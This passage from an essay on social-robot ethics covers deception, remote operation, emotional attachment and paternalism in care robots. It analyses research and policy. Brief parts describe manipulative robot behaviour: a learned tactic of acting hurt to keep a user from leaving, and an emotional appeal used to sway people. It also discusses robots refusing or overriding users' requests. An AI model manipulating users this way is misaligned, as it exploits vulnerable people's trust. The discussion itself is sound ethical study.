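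The public seems to agree that concealment is worst. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) reports a study by Andres Rosero and colleagues, who asked 498 people about written scenarios covering all three kinds. Participants disapproved most of a cleaning robot that secretly filmed a visitor. They disapproved less of a shop robot that falsely complained of pain, and were most tolerant of a care robot that told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would soon be home. The participants were judging lies told to other people, and Rosero cautions that live or simulated encounters would probably reveal more than short written descriptions.

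### The person behind the robot

In the Wizard of Oz technique, a hidden operator controls the robot. Kory Westlund and Breazeal explain in *Transparency, teleoperation, and children's understanding of social robots* that researchers use it especially often with children, because speech recognition works less well for children than for adults. A child who talks to such a robot may credit it with the operator's skill.

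Remote operation has since moved into products. In October 2025 the company 1X opened orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, and offered to have staff remotely guide it through chores it could not yet do alone. The owner agrees to this, but a dinner guest may not know that a stranger could be watching through the robot. A year earlier, staff had remotely assisted the Optimus robots that served drinks at a Tesla event, and at least one guest found out by asking a robot.

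Labelling rules work badly when a person is operating the robot. The planned Chinese standard would require a humanoid to keep reminding people that it is a robot, which is accurate but makes them less likely to suspect a human operator. The EU's disclosure rule protects people dealing with an AI system, and it does not obviously apply when they are dealing with a person through a machine. Danaher suggests asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, a question he names after Cyrano de Bergerac, who woos Roxane in Edmond Rostand's play by writing letters for another man. To answer it, a company would have to tell people when its staff take over and on whose behalf they are acting.

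*The wizard and I* (van Straten, Peter and Kühne, 2022) tested whether knowing that a person is operating a robot changes how children respond to it. In the study, 168 children aged 7 to 10 each met a small humanoid robot called Nao once. The researchers revealed the remote operation to some children and hid it from others. Children who knew about the operator saw the robot as less autonomous and less humanlike, but the researchers found no effect on how close they felt to it or how much they trusted it. The study doesn't show what happens over months, but it weakens the case for hiding the operator when the only reason is to win a child's confidence.

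### The case against deception, tested on one patient

The argument against deceptive robots is that whoever designed or supplied the robot wrongs the user, because the robot encourages a false belief that affects the user's interests, and the user has not agreed to be deceived. For example, a care home resident with dementia might hold Paro on her lap every afternoon and believe that it is a live animal.

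Some philosophers would deny that anyone deceives her. *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception* (Sorell and Draper, 2017) defines deception as the intentional creation of false beliefs. Paro's makers wanted to relieve stress, and Paro can comfort people who know that it is not a seal.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) reply in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that someone can be deceived without anyone intending it. Birds overlook a black peppered moth in a polluted wood, although the moth intends nothing. Some care homes give people with dementia ordinary baby dolls to stir memories of parenthood, and residents have tried to feed the dolls or offered them their own beds, which the toymakers never planned. On this view, a resident's false belief about Paro is enough for deception, and good intentions matter only to the question of blame. They are not a complete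 excuse, because developers and sellers share responsibility for harmful deceptions that they should have foreseen.

The dispute is partly about the word "deception", since both sides can accept that the resident is mistaken and that nobody planned it. A definition that doesn't require intent is more useful to designers, because they can find out what users believe and change the product accordingly, whatever its builders intended.

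Danaher also challenges the premise. His "ethical behaviourism" holds that outward behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's feelings. If a robot behaves consistently and completely as though it were fond of someone, that person is justified in believing that it is. Paro would fail this test, because it never eats, and staff recharge it through a plug shaped like a baby's dummy. More generally, Danaher sees no reason to trust a dog's whimper over a robot's merely because the dog is biological. But engineers gave the robot its whimper because people respond to whimpering, which makes the sound weaker evidence of distress than the dog's.

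The resident's belief affects her interests, but some of the effects are good. Sharkey and Sharkey accept the evidence that robot pets such as Paro can improve the health and well-being of vulnerable people. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, screened 1,518 publications and analysed 248. They list deception about relationships both as a hazard for people in care and as an unsettled question, because some benefits, including lower stress and more conversation between residents and relatives, may be easier to achieve if carers accept some deception. They catalogue arguments without weighing them, and warn that much of this literature consists of "speculative hope and fear". Their review therefore shows that deception is a common concern among ethicists, but it does not measure how often deception causes harm.

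Sharkey and Sharkey trace the harms to two mistakes. People who think a robot cares about them may confide in it, worry about it or neglect human company. People who overrate its understanding may give it work it cannot do, such as minding a child, when it may be unable to tell whether the child is about to use scissors for a craft project or put them in a toaster. Staff can check for the harms most likely to affect the resident by watching whether she worries about feeding Paro or loses sleep looking after it.

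The philosopher Robert Sparrow would object even if she came to no harm. He argues that an imaginary relationship with a robot violates a duty to see the world as it is. That duty is hard to apply to someone whose illness prevents her from fulfilling it, although it might still be a reason to fault the staff who hand her the seal.

Many users agree to an illusion. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares technologies that create such illusions to a magic show, which the magician and the audience perform together. Prescott makes a similar point about films, which can move people who know what they are watching. A woman who enjoys ElliQ's chatter and understands where it comes from is like these audiences, but the resident with Paro is not, because she doesn't know that there is a performance.

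Early in her illness, she might have said that she would welcome a robot animal later on. Such a wish would matter, but few people leave such instructions. A guardian could consent for her now, which would authorise the carers to use the robot but would not make her a willing participant in the illusion.

Unless she left such a wish, all three premises are true of her. If her belief does her more harm than good, it is hard to deny that someone wrongs her. If it does her good, the premises show only that her carers need a justification. Sharkey and Sharkey would allow one, because they consider deception wrong when its effects are harmful. Sorell and Draper would condemn the deception only if the deceiver were manipulating her for personal benefit. That standard is too lenient, because it would excuse a well-meant robot that kept her awake every night.

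### Lifting the curtain

The British principle on deception has two wordings, and Paro complies with only one of them. The version for general readers forbids using "the illusion of emotions and intent" to exploit vulnerable users, and nobody is exploiting the resident. The semi-legal version adds that a robot's machine nature should be transparent, and Paro's is not transparent to her.

Collins (2017), in *Vulnerable users*, argues that both parts of the semi-legal wording are fundamentally flawed because the group left "deceptive", "vulnerable" and "machine nature" undefined. The resident's case supports at least some of this criticism, because Paro's machine nature is obvious to the nurse who charges it and the principle doesn't specify whose understanding counts.

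Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, defends the principle as a way to stop people investing too much in their machines. Her example is an owner who hires a house sitter so that the robot won't be lonely. Some roboticists object that a robot can't relieve loneliness without deception. Bryson answers that experiments should test this claim, and that it is unlikely to be true because people become so attached to fictional characters and to objects that plainly cannot think. If deception did prove necessary, people could then debate its harms and benefits. Others object that robots may one day be more than ordinary machines. She replies that makers could be open about that too.

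Her reply on loneliness is persuasive for users who can enjoy a fiction while knowing it is one, but less so for the resident, who may no longer be able to do that. It also does not resolve Collins's complaint, since a designer still has to decide what transparency requires.

Boden and colleagues considered putting their "lift the curtain" compromise into practice with a visible bar code on every robot, or a register where owners could look up its functions. Either would help only a user who suspects there is something to find out, understands the answer and remembers it. The resident may be unable to do any of this. If a nurse tells her at breakfast that Paro is a machine, she may have forgotten by lunch. Correcting her every day could upset her each time without leaving her better informed.

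Someone else can find out what the robot really is and does on the resident's behalf, as a parent might look up a child's robot. A daughter who knows what Paro is can refuse to pay if a manufacturer claims it needs expensive treats. She can also notice whether her mother is anxious about it. This protects the resident from exploitation, provided someone attentive does the checking, but it does not correct her belief. Care homes that rely on the compromise need to name a person to do the checking for residents who have no visitors.

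The roboticist Matthias Scheutz has proposed a legal requirement that robots continually remind users that they are machines without emotions. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that reminders would prevent attachment, and point out that they could spoil the comfort some people get from a robot pet. If only the illusion calmed the resident, a duty to remind her would conflict in practice with a duty to relieve her distress. The planned Chinese standard would avoid this conflict only because Paro is not humanoid. Sharkey and Sharkey would rather put the burden of proof on manufacturers, as drug regulation does. A robot for young children or vulnerable older people would be prohibited until its manufacturer showed convincing evidence of benefit.

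### What openness does to trust and liking

Several experiments with children bear on Bryson's challenge. In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (2020), van Straten, Peter and colleagues had 144 children aged 8 and 9 interact with a Nao robot. Some of them learned that the robot lacked human capacities such as emotion and self-consciousness. These children saw it as less alive, less humanlike and less similar to themselves than the others did, and they trusted it less, but they felt no less close to it. In a further experiment with 276 children aged 8 to 10, the robot itself gave the information, and both trust and closeness fell, partly because the children attributed fewer human qualities to it.

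Openness can therefore make a robot less appealing, although the evidence on closeness is mixed. The drop in trust is not necessarily bad. A child who stops believing that a robot understands her problems has learned something true and is less likely to depend on it for advice it cannot give. Trust is worth preserving where the robot is reliable, for instance when it consistently gives correct answers in a lesson.

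Children can make this kind of distinction. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) ran three studies with 287 children aged 6 to 9, using identical-looking humanoid robots described as having different mental capacities. On factual matters, the children trusted a robot described as able to think and perceive over one described as having social and emotional capacities, but they showed no such preference on social matters. Their ratings of the robots began to differ only between the ages of 7 and 8, so younger children may benefit less from an honest description.

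Explaining a robot's behaviour is different from explaining what the robot is. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) describes an experiment that varied whether a robot's behaviour was explainable, legible and predictable. Behaviour is legible when people can tell the robot's aim from its movements. All three qualities affected how far people accepted the robot and how much they trusted its performance, and explainability and legibility also affected moral trust. None had a significant effect on anxiety.

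The medium of such explanations also matters. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), participants who shared control with a robot rated visual feedback about its plan above auditory feedback for understanding the plan and for trust (p = 0.001 in each case). But a designer could show every planned movement on a screen and still leave the user convinced that the robot loves her.

### Levels of deception

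Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, want designers to choose deliberately how much illusion a product needs. They classify a system by what its appearance, speech and behaviour imply about it, regardless of what users believe.

| Level | What the system claims | Example | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No human likeness and no agency | A vacuum cleaner that does not speak | Cleaning, delivery, search and rescue |
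| 1 | Human likeness, with open statements that it is a machine | An assistant that adds "I am just a robot" | The standard for most applications |
| 2 | Human likeness and agency, without correcting the user | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" | Where there is a strong reason, such as better learning or health |
| 3 | A self with feelings, beliefs or desires | A robot that says it will be upset if a patient skips chemotherapy drugs | Rare life-or-death situations |

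At every level, the user or a guardian would first have to give explicit consent. The authors envision a conversation about the system's aims, methods and risks, with example scenarios, because few people read user agreements closely.

A few words can change a robot's level. A vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" jumps from level 0 to level 3, because it uses human speech, calls itself "I" and claims it can love. If it adds that it is only a robot and cannot love anything, it drops to level 1. Babel and colleagues also apply the levels to an earlier experiment in which a Nao robot tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. It told some participants that its computer vision system had counted the beans, and others that it would be happy if they used its guess. Babel and colleagues place the emotional appeal close to level 3. It was significantly more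 influential, although it gave no information about the number of beans.

That result shows why level 3 needs strict limits. In the tablet case, a robot that said it would be upset might get a competent woman to take a medicine she had decided to refuse. Babel and colleagues recognise that level 3 systems may already fall under the EU's ban on manipulative AI. They also concede that level 1 may not work for a tutor or a companion. They add that if children use a level 2 robot, adults have to decide when to tell them the truth, a difficulty they call "Santa Claus AI".

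The levels measure how much human likeness a robot claims, which is a poor guide to how much harm it does. On this framework, even a robot that can't speak claims human likeness if it expresses emotions through movement. Paro would rank near level 3, alongside suicide intervention, although it is usually used to calm people by sitting on their laps. A talking robot that regularly says it is a machine would count as level 1, even if the resident forgot each reminder within minutes. To work for residents like her, the framework would need to consider what users can understand and remember. For people who can retain a correction, its instruction to start at level 1 and justify anything higher is clearer for designers than the British principle.

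## Emotional bonds: comfort against dependence

People can know that a robot is a machine and still grow fond of it. So even after designers settle what a robot must disclose, they have to decide how strong a bond it should encourage. Riek and Howard raise this question about robots that help disabled people with daily tasks. They expect some bonding whatever shape the robot has, and their code leaves the designer to decide how much to encourage.

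### Liking, attachment and dependence

A woman who enjoys ElliQ's jokes likes the robot. She is attached to it if she has a bond with that particular robot and would miss it. She is emotionally dependent on it if the attachment is so strong that she neglects other needs, such as seeing her friends, or comes to harm when someone takes the robot away. Attachment can be harmless. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites a four-year study of 19 families with reading robots. Eighteen kept the robot after the children had outgrown it and went on charging it and displaying it at home, which looks like attachment without dependence.

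Researchers usually measure liking by asking people to rate how likeable a robot is. Attachment is harder to measure. Van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, found no established questionnaire for attachment to robots, so they adapted one about attachment to objects. Participants rated nine statements, such as "I have feelings for Pepper", on a five-point scale, and the average was their attachment score. The researchers also interviewed 14 older adults and asked whether they would miss the robot. Four said yes, but two of those four had low attachment scores, so the interview answers and the scores did not always match.

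Neither method measures dependence. Detecting it requires comparing how a person eats, sleeps and socializes before the robot arrives, while it is there and after it is gone. This takes months, and Wu, Geng and Zhou (2025), in *From Para-social Interaction to Attachment*, found a lack of long-term studies in their review of about 20 years of research on emotional relationships with AI.

### Why the two guidelines collide

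Riek and Howard's code requires designers always to respect people's emotional needs. For a lonely woman, this favours a warm robot that greets her by name, remembers her grandson and sounds pleased when she comes home. BS 8611 lists robot addiction as a hazard, and the planned Chinese standard would ban designs that induce dependence. Both give designers reason to limit the features that make the robot warm. Wu, Geng and Zhou conclude that a person's loneliness and an AI's human likeness and responsiveness all affect whether the person becomes attached to it. The lonely people who have the most to gain from a warm robot may therefore also be the most at risk of becoming dependent on it.

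Attachment also has practical benefits. In *The Need for Ethical Principles and Guidelines in Social Robots*, van Maris and colleagues point out that people who are attached to a robot use it more often, and so benefit more from its reminders and other help. But they may also trust it too much, or go to trouble to meet needs it only seems to have. In *The phenomenon of attachment to 'social' robots* (2024), the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, calls on scientists to be vigilant.

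For many users, one design can satisfy both guidelines. A warm robot can still end a conversation at dinner time or suggest a call to the grandson. In *Effect of social robots in reducing loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Murayama and Takase (2025) gave a robot called BOCCO emo to lonely people living alone in and around Tokyo. It helps its users talk to relatives and human operators, so much of the warmth comes from people. The guidelines conflict in practice only when the same feature both comforts a user and leads her to neglect something else. This would happen if the pleased voice that cheers the woman up were also the reason she stayed at home. How much designers should worry about such cases depends on how much comfort robots provide and how often attachment turns into dependence.

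### Evidence of comfort

Recent meta-analyses, which pool many studies, have mixed results. The table gives each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. Positive numbers mean better results with the robot.

| Outcome | Source | Studies | People | Improvement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness in older adults, all study designs | Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025), *Wired for companionship* | 19 | 1,083 | 0.59 (0.26 to 0.92) |
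| Loneliness in older adults, randomised trials only | *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (2026) | 3 | 190 | 0.67 (−1.23 to 2.57) |
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as anxiety and apathy | Kim and Jeon (2026), *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* | 6 | 650 | 0.44 (0.03 to 0.84) |
| Agitation | Kim and Jeon | 4 | 484 | 0.32 (−0.07 to 0.71) |
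| Depression | Kim and Jeon | 7 | 620 | 0.20 (−0.08 to 0.49) |
| Quality of life | Kim and Jeon | 5 | 472 | 0.15 (−0.41 to 0.71) |

The two estimates for loneliness are similar in size, but only the first is statistically significant, and it rests on weaker studies. Eleven of the 19 had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from the researchers' visits or the novelty of taking part. Six of the studies tested voice assistants, including Amazon's Alexa, which many people would not call robots. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash also found signs that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. They suggest that such results could instead be rare because a robot is unlikely to make anyone much lonelier, but they accept that their estimate may be too high. People in institutions benefited more than people in their own homes, where products like ElliQ are used.

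Kim and Jeon examined 34 randomised trials with 2,476 participants, from children with autism to older people with dementia. Only the result for neuropsychiatric symptoms was statistically significant, and it lost significance in five of the six analyses that each left out one study. The effect in a new care home could plausibly be anywhere from −0.42 to 1.30, so some homes might see no benefit or even harm. They conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine clinical use. A few individual results are much better. In one four-month trial in care homes, Joy for All robot pets reduced symptoms by 1.05 standard deviations.

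*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Paro helps when staff do little more than put it on the table. The Japanese trial randomly assigned six group homes for people with dementia to one or three hour-long sessions a week for a month, and analysed results for 85 residents. Staff rated how severe 12 symptoms were and how much of a burden each placed on them. Compared with one session a week, three sessions reduced the burden score by 3.29 points out of 60 (p = 0.030). The difference in residents' symptoms was not significant (p = 0.068), although the pandemic had ended the trial early, with far fewer people than planned.

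The staff who gave the ratings knew how often Paro visited, and no group went without it, so the trial cannot show how much Paro helped overall. Paro's clearest benefit was to the carers. This matters because exhausted staff give worse care, but helping carers is different from meeting a resident's emotional needs.

Kim and Jeon planned to pool seven outcomes, none of which was attachment or dependence. Researchers have therefore tested the benefits of companion robots far more thoroughly than this risk, and a lack of reported dependence in such trials is only weak reassurance.

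### Evidence of attachment

Van Maris and colleagues measured attachment over time in two British retirement villages, among people aged 61 to 90 with no diagnosed cognitive impairment. Over four weeks, each person had eight conversations of five to eight minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot, about the wonders of the ancient and modern worlds. Ten people met an emotive Pepper in four sessions and a neutral one in the other four. The emotive version raised its chin, spoke faster and made larger gestures for happy subjects, and did the opposite for sad ones. Four more people met only the neutral version.

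Attachment was low for five people, medium for seven and high for two. It did not change significantly over the month, and people were no more attached after the emotive sessions than after the neutral ones (p = 0.55). However, those who had met both versions agreed more strongly that they had feelings for Pepper than those who had met only the neutral one. Three people judged the robot deceptive after the researchers explained what they meant by emotional deception. All three found this acceptable because a colder robot would have been less pleasant. Two of them were the most attached people in the study.

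The paper infers that older adults may not be distressed if such a robot breaks or goes away. This is reasonable for a robot that lectures on the Colossus of Rhodes for an hour in total, but the study provides little evidence about a companion that chats every day for a year. Its sample of 14 people is also too small to rule out an effect of emotive behaviour. The two highly attached participants are the more useful finding for designers, because an average can hide the few users whom a guideline against dependence is meant to protect. Both already scored high at the first measurement, after at most about half an hour with Pepper.

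### When the robot goes away

Losing a robot can hurt someone even if having it did them no harm. A child may do well with a robot for two years, see plenty of friends, and still grieve when it stops working. Making the robot less affectionate would reduce that grief only by reducing what the child gained from it. It is better to control how and when the child loses the robot, which a company or research team usually decides.

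Researchers can plan for a robot's withdrawal before a study starts, as Riek and Howard advise for therapeutic robots. Van Maris and colleagues gave each participant a photograph taken with Pepper and contact details in case they wanted to see it again. Such measures require few resources and work best when participants can still reach the researchers.

Moxie was a blue robot about a foot tall, with large green eyes and the voice of a boy of about eight. The American company Embodied sold it to help children practise skills such as taking turns and managing their emotions, and Yang and colleagues report that it reached tens of thousands of American families. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing. In its *Closing FAQs*, the company told parents that an investor had pulled out, that Moxie would probably stop working within days, and that it could not offer refunds. The FAQs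 included a letter to help parents explain the news to their children. The terms of service had allowed Embodied to end the service at any time without notice.

Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* describes farewell videos that families posted, several of which show children crying. The videos show that some children were distressed, but not how long the distress lasted or how common it was, since parents of indifferent children had little reason to film them.

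Embodied also told parents that Moxie could not run without its cloud servers. Within weeks, and before the servers were due to close on 30 January 2025, it released software that let owners run the robot from a home computer, according to Robots-Blog's *OpenMoxie Release*. Parents had to install it themselves, and the company's letter of the same title referred anyone who needed help to a Reddit forum and a TikTok video. The release showed that total reliance on the cloud had been a design decision. If Embodied had built and tested a local version before selling the robot, the company's failure would not have meant the sudden loss of a companion.

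Yang and colleagues showed four minutes of the farewell videos to 72 American adults and asked who was responsible for the children's suffering. Participants most often blamed the company, but also developers, marketers, parents and the government. Many wanted robots to keep some basic functions when offline. They split almost evenly on whether the service should have to continue after a company closes. Some opponents argued that no bankrupt business can keep servers running, and others that a continued service would prolong an unhealthy dependence. The survey measures what adults thought just after watching crying children, so it is poor evidence of harm, but the objection about dependence is a good one. Keeping the robot running spares a dependent child the harm of withdrawal but prolongs the harm of dependence. Tapering the robot's use over several weeks could reduce both harms, if the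 company has the money and software to do it.

When the company behind the home robot Jibo was about to switch off its servers, Jibo told its owners that their time together had been a pleasure. In *The Need for Ethical Principles and Guidelines in Social Robots*, van Maris and colleagues criticise this message for implying that Jibo understood what was happening. They propose that robots give only useful information and no personal opinions. This rule would avoid giving people a false impression, but a bare shutdown notice might be harder on a child attached to the robot. A parent or a company employee could sincerely say the kind words instead.

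### The emotional clauses in the Chinese texts

The two Chinese texts of late 2026 go further on emotional bonds than the earlier guidelines. They followed a surge of commercial interest. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports that UBTech took more than 13,361 advance orders for a lifelike humanoid within about a week of its launch on 30 June, over ten times the number of full-size humanoids it sold in all of 2025. UBTech markets the robot for "emotional companionship" but says it is not a boyfriend, girlfriend or partner.

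The science ministry's advisory guidelines require developers of robots for emotional interaction or long-term companionship to assess the risks of attachment, dependence on the relationship, and difficulty in leaving it. As 温 reports, developers must also provide ways to exit an interaction and end the relationship.

The guidelines' ban on optimising for longer use or stronger attachment, which 刘 describes as a red line, restricts what developers aim for without capping how attached users may become. Suppose a robot learns from experience which remarks to make. If its software rewards remarks that keep the user talking, the robot may learn to act hurt when she gets up to leave. If the software rewards improvements in her mood or more frequent calls to her family, she may still grow fond of the robot, but it has no incentive to keep her from leaving. An auditor can check the reward in the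 code, which is much easier than measuring a user's dependence.

Paro is a doubtful case because it becomes more affectionate towards people who handle it often, as Inoue and colleagues explain. Its makers could say that this is meant to calm patients, and a critic could answer that it does so by strengthening the bond. A company could also easily evade the clause by optimising for something that closely tracks attachment, such as renewed subscriptions. Reviewers would need to examine what the robot has learned to do as well as its official goal.

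Stan reports that the industry ministry, which is planning the standard for humanoids, is concerned about "the distortion of human-robot emotional bonds". 周 and 张 describe the standard's rule that users confirm intimate contact. The rule is easy to apply to a hug, because the robot can open its arms and wait. It is harder to apply when a robot washes someone who can no longer understand a request for confirmation, and a single confirmation on the first day would do little to protect her on a day when she pulls away.

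### A one-touch control and a user with dementia

The planned standard would also require a one-touch control that turns off the robot's emotional mode. Suppose a lonely widower with dementia lives at home with a humanoid that laughs at his jokes and tells him it missed him. His daughter wants the emotional mode off, and as far as anyone can tell, he wants it on. Which of them may decide depends on who has authority over a shared robot, but we should first ask what turning the mode off would do for him.

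If he eats and sleeps well and still goes to his day centre, the guideline against dependence gives no reason to intervene. His daughter may find the friendship undignified, but her embarrassment doesn't show that it harms him. If he has begun to skip the day centre so that the robot won't be alone, the guidelines conflict. Leaving the mode on allows the neglect to continue, while turning it off takes away what may be his main comfort.

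The evidence suggests that the control may not always remove the benefit along with the risk. In van Maris and colleagues' study, people enjoyed the neutral Pepper about as much as the emotive one. Inoue and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which Paro was associated with more engagement and less agitation whether it was on or off, perhaps because a soft seal is pleasant to hold. But neither study involved a talking companion that a person had known for months. The widower might feel that a friend had turned cold, and he might not remember the explanation.

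How a robot switches off also affects people. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), participants turned off a robotic arm. When its motors all cut out at once, most interpreted the movement as if the arm had died. When it folded itself up slowly, most said it had gone to sleep. The slow version also made the arm seem more likeable and more alive, so a gentler ending slightly strengthens the illusion of life that makes it hard to switch a robot off. Even so, the gentler ending is probably better for the widower.

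A better design would give his daughter more options than on and off. The robot could stop saying that it missed him, since that remark is the most likely to keep him at home, but still laugh at his jokes. When the day centre's bus arrives, it could wish him a good time and fold itself up to sleep. If that failed, she could turn off the emotional mode for part of each day over two weeks while a carer recorded his meals, sleep, mood and attendance at the centre. She could restore the mode if he got worse. One touch should also bring it back, because he may turn it off by accident and not know what he has lost.

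Critics can also object that nobody can ban dependence without defining it. Hours of use are a poor test, because a person who talks to a robot for six hours a day may be neglecting her friends or may have none left. People also rely on hearing aids every waking hour, and nobody calls that unhealthy. Grief at losing the robot is a poor test too, because it would count most dog owners as dependent on their dogs.

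This objection is strong against a legal limit on hours of use or on how fond a user may be, but weaker against rules about what the robot does. An inspector can check whether a robot begs its user to stay or discourages her from seeing other people, without deciding where attachment becomes dependence. For an individual user, carers can look for an activity she valued and has given up for the robot. The woman with no friends left has given up nothing for hers, and taking away its warmth would leave her with six empty hours a day unless somebody found her other company first.

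## A person's choices against that person's health and safety

Most of the main guidelines tell designers both to respect the user's autonomy and to protect the user from harm. These duties can conflict several times a day, whenever a care robot presses someone to take a tablet, get out of a chair or keep away from the stairs against their wishes. How designers should meet both duties depends partly on the meaning of "autonomy", which the guidelines use in three different senses.

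### Three meanings of autonomy

"Autonomy" can mean making one's own decisions, being able to carry them out, or living in one's own home without relying on others. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, use the word only for choosing one's own goals and means. They use "independence" for being able to act on a choice without other people's permission, help or money. A man who chooses to be a sailor but needs a shipping company to hire him has chosen autonomously, but he would be independent only if he owned a boat. They add that in discussions of old age, "independence" often means just staying clean, fed and unharmed without constant help.

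Li (2022), in *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era*, points out that autonomy includes both making decisions and carrying them out, and that a robot can strengthen one part while weakening another. A robot that stops someone with poor judgement from leaving a building may give her safety that her own decisions could not, but she loses the freedom to decide whether to go out.

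Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016) describe a fictional 78-year-old, Marie, in *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey a command?* Her leg ulcers will heal better if she moves about. She would rather stay in her chair and have the robot fetch her drinks. If the robot always obeys, it follows her decision, but she may lose the strength she needs to go on living at home. Refusing may preserve that strength but overrides her decision. A designer whose only guideline is to "promote autonomy" could justify either robot, because autonomy can mean making one's own decisions or being able to live independently.

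Even an alarm that reminds a woman to take her tablets at eight every morning may teach her to stop relying on her own memory. Draper and Sorell (2017), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, suggest that a robot might help her more if it reminded her only after she had missed a tablet, since she would first have the chance to remember. The robot would then have to monitor which tablets she takes.

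### What older people and carers preferred

Marie is one of four fictional people discussed in focus groups for ACCOMPANY, an EU-funded project that adapted a one-armed mobile robot, the Care-O-bot 3, for older people living alone. The project's researchers held 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, by Draper, Sorell and colleagues, reports 123 participants: 55 older people, 30 relatives and other informal carers, and 38 professional carers.

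- Marie ignores the robot's suggestions to walk, and tells her nurse that she is moving more.
- Frank, 89, has one friend to talk to about fishing and refuses to try an online forum.
- Nina, 70, is rude to her carers, so her robot withholds help until she says please.
- Louis, 75, falls about once a week and does not want the robot to alert his family.

Draper and Sorell report that participants tended to put autonomy above every other value except safety from serious harm. But participants seldom wanted one value simply to override another. Older people looked for compromises, such as letting Frank try the forum before he rejected it. Informal carers relied on persuasion. Professional carers preferred to negotiate, for instance by letting Marie schedule her walks around her favourite television programmes, but they were also the least willing to give way. One said that carers could no longer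 support Louis at home unless he accepted an alert when he fell.

The predominant view in every group was that the robot should call for help if Louis fell, even if he didn't want it to. The usual compromise gave him time to get up first and let him choose whom the robot would call, but didn't let him turn the alert off completely. One Dutch carer suggested waiting until he had been in the same spot for ten minutes, but the groups never agreed on a threshold.

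Many participants doubted that a robot could negotiate as a human carer does, and they disliked the idea of it giving orders. Some feared that Marie would become dehydrated if the robot refused to fetch her water. Bedaf and colleagues found that people generally welcomed reminders to take medicine but disagreed about a robot that prompts healthier habits. Several participants assumed that Marie had agreed to the robot's regime before it arrived, and concluded that she should either cooperate or give it back. Draper and colleagues consider this choice compatible with autonomy, since autonomous people often face hard choices. However, a woman who would have to enter a care home if she lost the robot might find the threat of losing it harder to resist than constant nagging.

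These findings are better evidence for the safety exception than for the priority of autonomy. Draper and Sorell had already argued that autonomy should come first, wrote scenarios in which their chosen values conflicted, and coded many of the transcripts themselves, so participants' agreement with them provides only modest support. The demand for a fall alert went against their ranking, and they concluded that safety might matter more than they had thought. The groups also included no older people with cognitive decline, the users for whom the question is hardest.

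### Weak and strong paternalism

Paternalism means overriding a person's present wish for her own good. It is weak when it serves a goal she has stated and strong when it serves one she has not accepted. A robot that urges Marie out of her chair is weakly paternalistic if she has told it that she wants to walk to the shops by spring. It is strongly paternalistic if she has never mentioned such a goal and the manufacturer thinks that people of her age should exercise.

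Other writers distinguish weak from strong paternalism differently. Draper and colleagues classify it by the means used, so encouraging someone is weak and preventing her from acting is strong. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called paternalism weak when it interferes with choices that are not substantially voluntary. Two designers who both promise to avoid strong paternalism can therefore build quite different robots.

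The argument that a robot may use only the weak form runs as follows:

1. Deciding what is good for someone against her own view takes judgement, empathy and knowledge of her life.
2. A robot has too little of these, and its designers have never met her.
3. When she has stated the goal herself, nobody else has to decide what is good for her.
4. So a robot may press her only towards goals she has stated.
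5. It may press her only mildly, because it may have misunderstood her and she may have changed her mind.

A critic can challenge the second premise by pointing out that robots are becoming more knowledgeable. That would weaken the argument, but the conclusion has other support. Even a doctor who fully understands the risk of a stroke must not force a competent patient to swallow a tablet, because that knowledge doesn't give the doctor authority over her. Better software would not give a robot that authority either.

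Suppose the 82-year-old woman with the anticoagulant asked her robot in January to help her avoid a stroke, and in June she refuses a dose. The robot may remind her of what she said, ask what has changed and offer the tablet once more. If she replies that she is tired of bruising and would rather take the risk, she has replaced her earlier goal, and any further pressure would be strong paternalism. In Eindhoven University of Technology's *The dilemmas of a care robot in the home*, the philosopher Lambèr Royakkers raises this case and warns that a robot that keeps pushing after a refusal could become authoritarian.

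The requirement of a stated goal is easy to abuse, because almost everyone would say yes to "staying healthy", and a designer could then cite that answer to justify nagging about salt, sleep and exercise. ElliQ already asks the user to consent to each health goal, which is a better model if the goals are specific. The user should be able to see at once which of her requests led to a prompt, and to withdraw that request.

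Neither condition permits the robot to call the nurse against her wishes. Draper and Sorell are more willing to allow it. They argue, by analogy with the fall alert, that a robot could by default warn someone once missed doses reached a dangerous level, though they recognise that other competent adults are free to ignore their treatment. But an alert the woman cannot turn off is harder to justify than one Louis cannot turn off. He may be on the floor, unable to call anyone, and may well want help by then, while she can telephone her nurse whenever she likes and has decided not to.

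### From a reminder to a blocked door

A robot can influence someone in many ways short of force. The table lists six, roughly from the gentlest to the strongest. None of the main guidelines contains such a scale, so the limits in the last column are inferences from their wording.

| Means | Example | Where the guidelines would probably draw the line |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | The robot mentions the tablet at breakfast | All permit it; Riek and Howard's rule on opting out suggests that she can turn it off |
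| Persuasion | It explains the risk and asks for her reasons | The freedom to refuse treatment, in the British commentary, suggests stopping once she has decided |
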